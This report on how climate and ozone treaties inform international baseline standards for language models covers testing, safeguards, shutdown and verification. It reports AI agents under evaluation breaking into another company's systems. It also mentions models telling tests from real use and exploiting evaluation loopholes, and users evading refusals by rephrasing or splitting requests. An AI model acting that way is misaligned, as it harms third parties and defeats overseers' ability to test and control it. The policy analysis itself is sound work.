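# International alliances for AI safety: what climate and cybersecurity cooperation shows about setting baseline standards for language models

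## What a safety alliance is and what a baseline standard for language models would contain

An international alliance for AI safety is a standing group of states, companies or both that agrees on common rules for building and releasing advanced AI systems. It may rest on a treaty or a voluntary charter. The rules discussed here form a baseline standard, the minimum that every member must meet, rather than the best practice of the most careful members. People who propose such alliances often argue from older agreements on ozone and climate, and from arrangements through which governments and companies share security warnings and accept each other's security tests.

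A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and can write, translate, answer questions and produce working code. It is a network of simple processing units. Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand, adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, whenever it makes a mistake (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies attempt it. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

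### Why the risks cross borders

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes a case in which someone in one country misuses a system from a second country to harm people in a third, for example through a cyberattack. The third country's laws may not bind the developer or the attacker. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may fail even within a state's own territory, because its residents can use foreign products and accidents abroad can affect them.

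Harm can also spread without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, warned that a local failure of this kind could spread across organisations and national borders. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

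If every state is exposed to harm from unsafe models, each benefits from the others' testing and has a reason to avoid paying for its own. Suppose ten countries each host one developer. Thorough testing costs each country $10 million a year, and each tested model spares every one of the ten countries $3 million in expected damage. (These figures are invented.) If all ten test, each pays $10 million and avoids $30 million in damage, for a net gain of $20 million. A country that stops testing while the other nine continue pays nothing and still avoids $27 million in damage, so it ends up $7 million better off. Economists call this free-riding: enjoying a benefit that others pay for without contributing. All ten countries have the same incentive to stop, but if they all do, each loses its $20 million net gain. Competition adds to this incentive. Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical rewards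 of rapid AI development to make states reluctant to regulate their own developers.

### What a baseline could require

A baseline for language models could cover testing before release, access for independent evaluators, safeguards against misuse, protection of the weights, incident reporting, and the ability to shut a model down. Most of these already appear as promises in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. An inspector could see much more of some than of others.

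Testing before release, or pre-deployment evaluation, means looking for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before the public can use a model. An inspector could read the test logs, compare their dates with the release date and rerun a sample. Such tests change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is less clear how much a pass means, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability may therefore go unnoticed, and results before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran the required tests, but confirming that the model is safe is much harder, so a baseline standard should not promise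 safety.

Evaluators also need enough access. With an ordinary customer account, they see only what the safeguards let through. With a version stripped of its safeguards, they can measure what the model can do, and with the weights and training records, they can start to look for the causes of its behavior. An inspector can check which versions the developer handed over, how many weeks before release, and whether the contract lets the evaluator publish an unwelcome result. Ho and colleagues note that some companies restrict access to stop rivals from imitating their models, and expected that even an international safety research project might struggle to get the access it needed.

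Safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals and output filters, are probably the easiest item to check from outside. Testers can spend a fixed number of hours trying to get forbidden help and record how often they succeed. According to Bengio and colleagues, such attacks have become more difficult, though users still sometimes get through by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Every model on the market might therefore fail a baseline that allowed no successful attacks. Members would have to agree on a tolerable success rate, which they could not determine by experiment.

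Protecting the weights means preventing theft. A thief with the file can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. An inspector could review who has access, examine the logs and commission a mock break-in, but could never directly observe that no theft had taken place. This requirement also conflicts with open-weight release, in which the developer deliberately publishes the file. Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models benefit research and users with few resources, but that their safeguards are easier to remove and nobody can recall the models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a framework for international cooperation, suggests releasing such models in phases, according to their capabilities and the risk of misuse. Under any rule, an open-weight model has to be checked before release, because the developer loses control of the file afterwards.

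Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell a named body, within a set time, about serious failures and near misses. An inspector can see which reports arrive and how late they are, but can learn of a missing report only if someone else knows about the incident, such as a victim outside the company or an employee willing to talk. This is a good reason to protect whistleblowers in the same rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the European Union's AI Act as a precedent because the Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. The definition of an incident also matters. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, relays one scholar's advice that developers settle in advance which events they must report.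 Otherwise, a company can decide afterwards that an embarrassing event did not qualify.

An inspector could check the last item, shutdown, by watching an unannounced drill and timing how long it takes to stop the model and replace it with an earlier version. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists both stop conditions and this kind of rollback among its suggested mechanisms. A shutdown rule that applied only from public release would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them. No shutdown rule can reach copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

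Verification means that someone other than the regulated party checks whether that party follows a rule. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sets out three levels: reviewing commitments and compliance records, testing how models and systems behave, and technical methods such as hardware that attests to what it has been running. Records are easy to review, but the developer writes them. The technical methods are the least mature. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal ones are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspection of data centres can often replace them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes protecting trade secrets by having inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Technical methods and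 inspections suit rules about how much computing power a developer uses. They would reveal little about whether a filter works or whether a company reports its failures, so a baseline of the kind described here would depend mainly on behavioural tests and on access to staff and records.

### Kinds of body and strengths of rule

An alliance can take four forms. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and those states must then bind their companies. A club gives its members benefits that outsiders don't get, or spares them penalties that outsiders face. In an industry forum, companies agree on rules for their own products. A technical network connects specialists or agencies that exchange methods and warnings, usually without power over anyone. These forms can overlap. For example, a treaty that restricts trade with states that haven't joined is also a club.

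A rule's legal form does not determine how strongly it binds. Members may declare a rule without checking compliance, review each other's progress without imposing penalties, or penalise breaches. Ho and colleagues describe a similar range in monitoring. The mildest example is the Paris Agreement on climate, under which states report on themselves. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization monitor whether countries adopt good regulations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out more intrusive inspections. In aviation, states also impose a penalty by refusing entry to flights from countries that lack the aviation body's certification.

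In this report, a rule is enforceable if someone other than the offender detects a breach and the offender faces a consequence, such as a fine, lost sales, a withdrawn certificate or expulsion. An agreement under which companies report only on themselves does not qualify, however severe its penalties, because nobody else checks for breaches. A network that publishes excellent test results does not qualify either if no customer or government acts on them. An enforceable rule can still fail to deter cheating, so the size of the penalty also matters. In the example of the ten countries, a penalty of 2 million dollars would make the testing rule enforceable, but cheating would still be 5 million dollars more profitable than compliance.

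A rule can also become less effective over time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found no structured way to judge whether proposed AI agreements are enforceable, so they built one on the principle that any capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be under control. As dangerous abilities come to need less computing power, more actors acquire that capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of computation at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". A baseline that covered only models above a fixed amount of training computation would move towards that point unless members kept revising the threshold.

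### How scholars sort the proposals, and why they reason from precedents

Ho and colleagues grouped the possible tasks of international AI governance into four model institutions. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, sorted 49 proposals into seven models. The two schemes are fairly compatible.

| Purpose of the body | A precedent that authors cite | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues | A main objection |
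|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Commission on Frontier AI | The science is less settled than climate science, and data are harder to get |
| Political consensus and norms | G7 | None | Broad groups may agree only on the lowest common denominator |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology |
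| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | The same organisation, if it monitors compliance | Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None | Help may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | It may lack access to models and draw safety researchers away from leading developers |
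| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries | Frontier AI Collaborative | It could spread dangerous technology along with the useful kind |

A baseline alliance belongs mostly under coordination and enforcement, where slow progress is a serious worry because frontier models change within months. Maas and Villalobos cite critics who point to the slow growth of the IAEA. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation after the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997.

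Most of these proposals copy something that already exists. Maas and Villalobos list the alternatives: regulating at home and letting the effects spread abroad, applying existing international law, adapting existing organisations, or inventing a wholly new kind of body. Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy, the most common one in proposals about catastrophic risk, can be useful even though AI differs from earlier technologies. Nuclear history gives scholars a vocabulary for strategic competition, makes bold proposals respectable enough to discuss, and supplies warnings. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union saw it as a bid to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Hatz also notes that historians of the subject admit the limits of such evidence, since each episode happened once and nobody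 can rerun it with one condition changed.

Climate and cybersecurity offer lessons that the nuclear case does not. Cybersecurity, like AI, concerns software that private companies build and change quickly, and climate policy has had to deal with free-riding among nearly all the world's states at once. Neither is similar enough to AI to copy directly. After consulting specialists on six international institutions, Microsoft advised focusing more on which functions AI governance needs than on which institution it resembles, and this seems sound.

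Four questions make such different cases comparable. The first is whom the alliance admits. Ho and colleagues observe that a club of like-minded states can decide more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later. The second is what the alliance measures, and whether anyone besides the member measures it. The third is what consequences a member faces for a breach. The fourth is what smaller states gain, meaning those with no frontier developer and little bargaining power. They share the risk without a say in how developers build the models, and many lack the money or staff to test a model themselves. Ho and colleagues suggest several ways to bring reluctant states in, including technical and financial help with meeting the standards, and access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part.

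## The Montreal Protocol: binding limits backed by trade bans and money

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the atmosphere's ozone layer, which filters out harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. An earlier treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, obliged states to work towards future measures but not to cut anything. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) ranks the protocol among the most successful mechanisms for dealing with an international risk. Few people dispute that it succeeded, but there is disagreement about why, and how much of it an AI alliance could copy depends on the reason.

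### How the treaty counts and cuts

Each country has to keep its consumption below a limit. Officials multiply the tonnes of each controlled chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a weight that compares the damage done by a tonne of it with the damage done by a tonne of CFC-11. They do this for production, imports and exports. Article 3, which East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), printed along with the rest of the treaty, then gives the formula:

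consumption = production + imports − exports

A hypothetical country that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) has a weighted production of 1,400 tonnes. If it imports 100 weighted tonnes and exports 300, its consumption is 1,200. From 1993, exports to countries outside the treaty no longer reduced a country's calculated consumption. If 200 of the 300 exported tonnes went to such countries, consumption rose to 1,400, and the exporter had less of its quota left for its own market. The calculation requires only customs records and figures from a small number of factories, not a count of products such as spray cans.

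Under the original schedule, industrialised countries had to limit their CFC consumption to the 1986 level from mid-1989, to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998. For halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, the schedule required only a freeze. Halving CFC use would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production and consumption in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

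The parties could move this fast because they can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without a new ratification. The change binds all of them, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Panels of independent experts report on the science, technology and costs before each review of the controls, which takes place at least every four years.

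### Who had to join, and what outsiders lost

The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The United States alone accounted for about a third, according to the Stimson Center, so without it nearly every other consumer would have had to ratify. The rule protected early members from making cuts while most of the world made none. The parties met both conditions in time for the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989.

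Article 4 restricted trade with states that stayed out of the treaty. The original text, reproduced in *Article 4* by the Ozone Secretariat (the treaty's UN office), required members to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's start. From 1993, developing countries inside the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-parties. The amended text on the Secretariat's site extends the import ban to groups of chemicals that the parties added later. A non-party could escape the ban by showing with data that it was meeting the same limits, so the penalty fell on states that refused the cuts.

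Article 5 let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person a year postpone each cut by ten years. In 1990, after some of the largest developing countries had declined to join without funding, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay the extra costs of compliance, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries sit on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other.

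The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports grants of $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, or roughly $130 million a year over three and a half decades. The Fund says its budget rose from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a smaller budget of $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left unspent from earlier periods, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

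Smaller states gained influence as well as grants. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed extending the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies were using to replace the older chemicals. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed to the extension seven years later in the Kigali Amendment.

### What it achieved

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies stay in place. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment. The scientific panel has published the executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone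 Depletion* (2026), and plans to release the full report at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of compliance. The 2025 hole was small, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. Scientists attribute the difference mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, and the Ozone Secretariat says recovery remains on track.

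Of the treaty's 198 parties, 175 have ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs (Ozone Secretariat, *Kigali Amendment*, 2026). It requires industrialised countries to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to make an 80 per cent cut, and a smaller group has until 2047 to reach 85 per cent. Almost all parties have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. If countries keep to the schedule, the amendment should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

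The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6 per cent is likely to leak over the rest of the century. That would delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, according to MIT.

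### Two breaches: Russia and CFC-11

Every party reports its production and trade data each year. An Implementation Committee of ten parties examines the figures and takes up cases of non-compliance. A case can begin with a complaint from another party, a query from the Secretariat or an admission by the offender. Responses range from technical help and formal warnings to the suspension of treaty rights, including trade with members and access to the Fund. The Stimson Center credits the milder responses, in which the committee names the offender, expresses concern and helps it to catch up.

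Russia was the protocol's first serious test. In May 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the CFC deadline of 1 January 1996, as would several of its neighbours. It had inherited the Soviet Union's factories and obligations, and its economy was in crisis. It could not draw on the Multilateral Fund because it did not count as a developing country. That December, over Russia's objections, the parties decided to support international aid for the phase-out, but tied it to regular reporting and restricted Russia's trade in the chemicals. Most of the aid came from a separate body, the Global Environment Facility. Meanwhile, smugglers were bringing CFCs, many thought to be Russian, into Western markets where legal supplies had become scarce and expensive. In 1998 donor governments agreed, through the World Bank, to pay Russia's remaining producers to close. Production ended in December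 2000, five years late.

Russia had announced its breach, but nobody announced the one involving CFC-11. Countries had reported almost no production of the gas for years, and the ban had covered developing countries since 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast as before. Old refrigerators and foam still leak the gas, but those leaks should decline as the stock shrinks. Montzka's team calculated that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and that the most likely source was new production somewhere in eastern Asia.

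The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, approached Chinese makers of insulating foam in 2018, and companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol published measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air had come from when CFC-11 levels spiked, and then estimated each region's emissions. They estimated that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. The monitoring network had too few stations near other industrial regions to locate the rest.

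China inspected foam manufacturers and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their level before the rise. The parties asked for more research and never formally found China in breach, so the treaty's own sanctions played no direct part. Emissions fell because independent measurements publicly exposed the cheating and the Chinese government was able to police its factories once it chose to. But the first public report came about six years after the cheating began.

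Measurements now show a similar gap, with more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reports can account for. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties encouraged members to share emissions data voluntarily and asked for further analysis. They could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Two months earlier, the World Meteorological Organization had warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, as Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported. The Multilateral Fund has at least decided to pay for pilot monitoring projects, as its *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) announced in July.

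### Was it the trade ban?

The usual account gives much of the credit to the trade ban. The Stimson Center calls the threat of restrictions a significant incentive both to join and to comply. The logic is sound, especially for countries that imported their CFCs, because once the producing countries had joined, staying out meant losing their suppliers. The ban also removed the incentive to move a factory to a non-member and export back to members. But almost every state joined, so no major economy was subject to the ban for long, and its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes around 1990.

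China and India offer the best evidence that the trade ban was not enough. Both knew about it from 1987 and stayed out. They had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves, so they could tolerate losing access to imports. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had promised to pay developing countries' extra costs and to transfer technology. The Kigali Amendment supports the same conclusion. Its ban on HFC trade with non-parties does not begin until 2033, yet 175 parties have already ratified. Some may have ratified in anticipation of the ban, but grants and available alternatives seem a simpler explanation.

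The industry's structure mattered too. Only about 15 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals when the treaty was new, by one count that the Stimson Center cites. DuPont, an American company and the largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation for years, but it endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. By then it expected controls at home anyway, and a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. Replacements were also harder to make and sold for more, which favoured large chemical companies with research laboratories.

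The treaty's limits helped to create substitutes for CFCs, though probably only because the chemistry was already within reach. Chemists knew of promising candidates in 1987, but nobody, including DuPont, was yet selling a replacement at scale for refrigeration and several other major uses. Companies invested in alternatives once they saw that controls were coming.

The costs and benefits for the United States may matter more than any of this. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion over the long term, and that the benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States was the largest CFC consumer, and unlike the ten countries in the earlier example, it stood to gain from acting alone and had little reason to free-ride. This American interest came before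 the trade ban, which suggests that self-interest and a handful of adaptable companies got the treaty started, money brought in the large developing countries, and the trade ban discouraged anyone from profiting outside the treaty.

### What language models share with CFCs

Frontier AI resembles the CFC industry most in having few producers, most of which an alliance could reach through a few governments. The resemblance is weaker for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can copy it without limit, which a buyer of CFC-11 cannot do.

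Measurement is a bigger difficulty. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it, so the formula can give it a fixed weighting. Training computation is the nearest equivalent for a model, but its weighting would keep changing, and behavioural tests are less reliable than weighing a chemical. AI also has no counterpart to the island stations that detected the CFC-11 cheating. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but no instrument abroad can detect that a company has skipped its tests on a model it is still using internally. A rule that exempted internal models would also rest on an assumption much like the one about leaking raw materials, and the Hugging Face break-in has already cast doubt on it.

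Whether a substitute exists depends on what the alliance requires. If it requires testing and safeguards, a model that meets the standard can replace one that doesn't for most customers, with some delay and expense. If it tries to remove a dangerous ability, the comparison with CFCs fails wherever that ability is also valuable. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The Montreal precedent therefore supports a baseline for how companies test and release models much better than it supports a phase-out of powerful ones. Governments have a reason to hesitate even over a baseline, because they may expect a military advantage from better models, which they did not expect from better refrigerants.

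Some of the treaty's mechanisms would be easier to copy for AI than its economic conditions. An AI alliance could bring its rules into force only once its members host a set share of frontier development, so that cautious states do not bind themselves alone. It could also let members tighten existing test requirements by a vote that binds them all, which would help the rules keep up with a technology that changes within months. A fund the size of the ozone fund would be cheap by the industry's standards, because the ozone fund's average annual grants total less than the cost of building one leading model.

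## The Paris Agreement and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance: pledges without penalties

The Montreal Protocol attached penalties to common limits. Climate negotiators tried the same approach in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and then abandoned it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and the others review its progress, but nobody penalises it for falling short. Diplomats call this pledge and review. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance applied a similar idea to companies from 2021 until its members closed it in 2025. The safety pledges AI companies have made so far mostly take the same form.

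### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. The protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, refused to ratify, so the remaining countries could not reach the threshold without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A participation threshold therefore lets large countries that have not yet joined demand concessions. An AI alliance that waited for members hosting 80 per cent of frontier development would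 give the United States a veto.

A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent. For example, if a country with a limit of 500 million tonnes emitted 540 million, its next limit would shrink by 52 million tonnes (40 million × 1.3). It would also have to submit a plan for catching up, and it would lose the right to sell allowances to other countries. But the main penalty took effect only in the next period, and each country negotiated its own limit for that period, so an offender could ask for a looser limit or refuse to accept one.

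Canada avoided its obligations by withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but they rose well above it. The government announced the withdrawal in December 2011, and its environment minister said that compliance would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but accepted no limits for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set the limits for the second period entered into force on the last day of that period.

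Igor Shishlov and colleagues calculated in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in Kyoto as full participants had met their first targets, although nine had needed credits from abroad and the collapse of Soviet-era industry had made the combined target easy to reach. Kyoto's penalty may therefore have worked on countries that were close to their targets anyway, but it did not stop the country facing the largest bill from leaving.

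### How the Paris Agreement works

The Paris negotiators prioritized wide participation. Almost every state joined, and the agreement has 194 parties even without the United States. Every five years each party must submit a national pledge, formally a "nationally determined contribution", which should go further than its last one. Parties are also legally required to take steps at home to pursue the pledge and to report on progress, but not to reach the target. Countries choose what kind of target to set, which makes their efforts hard to compare. For example, one may promise to cut emissions relative to a past year, and another to cut emissions per unit of economic output.

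Three procedures follow the pledge:

- Under the transparency framework, governments report on emissions and progress every two years, starting in 2024. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments can question the country in an open session. The experts check whether the information is complete and consistent, but they may not judge whether the pledge is adequate. The poorest countries and small island states can decide for themselves how much and how often to report.
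- The global stocktake adds up the world's progress every five years. The first took place in 2023. It assesses all countries together, so it doesn't single out the ones that are behind.
- A compliance committee of twelve experts can open a case when a country fails to submit a pledge or a report. The agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can discuss the problem, help the country to find support, recommend a plan and publish its findings. It can't open a case because a country has missed its target.

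Even the binding duties have proved hard to enforce. Countries had to submit their pledges for 2035 by February 2025, and 95 per cent of them missed the deadline, according to *UNEP* (Tandon and Keating, 2025), an article on that year's assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). By the end of September, 64 parties had submitted or announced a pledge. About two-thirds of countries had done so by UNEP's next assessment, in October 2026, and those that were late faced no penalty.

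Smaller states gained more from Paris than its weak compliance rules suggest. Small island states, some of which could lose most of their land to the sea, got a goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C added to the text, alongside the older goal of staying "well below" 2°C. Many developing countries also split their pledges into cuts they will make on their own and cuts that depend on foreign money. These pledges make public how much money the further cuts would require, though no particular donor has to pay.

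### Warming projections since 2015

According to UNEP's 2025 assessment, the policies in place when countries adopted the Paris Agreement would have led to just under 4°C of warming this century. In its 2026 assessment, UNEP expects 2.8°C on current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their latest pledges in full, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports. UNEP no longer considers it possible to keep warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding that level by more than 0.1°C.

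UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as the year before. The best path still open, on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and then falls, requires a cut of 45 per cent by 2035, but the pledges would deliver only 11–15 per cent. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

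The projections cannot show how much of the improvement from almost 4°C to 2.8°C is due to the agreement, because they do not separate its effect from everything else that happened after 2015. Tandon and Keating report that UNEP calls the agreement's role "pivotal", but a UN agency is not a neutral judge of a UN treaty. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. German subsidies and Chinese factories were already making solar panels cheaper before Paris, and people would have bought cheap panels without a treaty. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but some of those policies, such as the European Union's carbon market, are older than the agreement. Revised methods also account for part of any change between assessments, including a third of the 0.3°C fall in the projections UNEP published in 2025.

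The agreement seems to have led nearly every state to publish a target and report progress on a common timetable, which Kyoto never did. It has probably strengthened some domestic policies too. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of the national climate law, which took its temperature goal from Paris, and parliament tightened the country's targets within months. Domestic courts can thus enforce a pledge that carries no international penalty, at least where they are independent and a national law repeats the pledge. Any estimate of how much the agreement contributed to the 1.2°C improvement is a guess.

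Another problem is that countries choose their own targets, and an easy target makes a country look compliant. According to Tandon and Keating, Turkey and Russia are on course to cut emissions faster than they pledged, while Britain and Canada will probably miss their targets. These results are weak evidence of which countries are trying harder. AI developers who write their own safety thresholds could also look compliant by setting easy ones. A review of pledges therefore needs to measure the targets against a common standard, as well as check whether each member kept its own promise.

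### The United States leaves twice

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and remains outside it. A party may give notice once the agreement has been in force for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017 but could not give notice until November 2019, so the country left in November 2020, one day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump started the second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025. The three-year wait had already passed, so the exit took effect on 27 January 2026. The White House announced the same month that it would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which a state must belong to before it can join the Paris Agreement.

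President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate to ratify it, which made joining quick but also let a later president leave without the Senate. If the United States joined an AI alliance the same way, the alliance would face the same risk of US withdrawal every four years.

No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The damage so far looks modest: Tandon and Keating report that the exit cancels about 0.1°C of the progress in UNEP's projections. UNEP also raised its estimate of American emissions in 2030 by a billion tonnes in a single year, mainly because of policy reversals, but lower estimates for China and several other countries outweighed the increase. An agreement that requires little of its members can survive the loss of a very large one, because the others' efforts did not depend on that member taking part. A testing rule for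 frontier models would be less likely to survive such a loss, because a few American companies could gain an immediate commercial advantage by skipping the tests.

### The rise and end of the banking alliance

Banks cause few emissions directly, but their loans pay for power stations, steelworks and oil fields. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with the help of UNEP's Finance Initiative, a partnership between the UN and financial companies. According to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*, members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment into line with a path to net zero by 2050, meaning that removals would balance any remaining emissions. Each bank had 18 months after joining to set targets for 2030 and 2050, and from 2030 it would set intermediate targets every five years.

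The alliance grew quickly. By July 2021 it had 53 banks from 27 countries, with almost a quarter of the world's banking assets (UNEP FI, 2021). At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40 per cent of those assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). The campaign group BankTrack had objected from the start that members did not have to begin reducing their fossil fuel finance immediately. A bank could benefit from the reputation of membership for a year and a half before setting any targets. Members did tighten the rules in March 2024, when they voted to count the emissions of clients for whom they arrange bond and share issues. UNEP FI (2024) describes these as the largest source of attributable emissions for some banks.

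Nine months later, the large American banks began to leave. Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase withdrew between early December 2024 and early January 2025, before Trump's inauguration. Canada's six largest banks had left by the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025).

In April the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. The alliance's chair told Reuters that the change reflected how slowly the real economy was moving (Furness, 2025, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*). The 2024 version had named only 1.5°C, but members now had to aim for warming "well below" 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. Setting targets for 2030 and 2050 became a recommendation (Global Trade Review, *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*).

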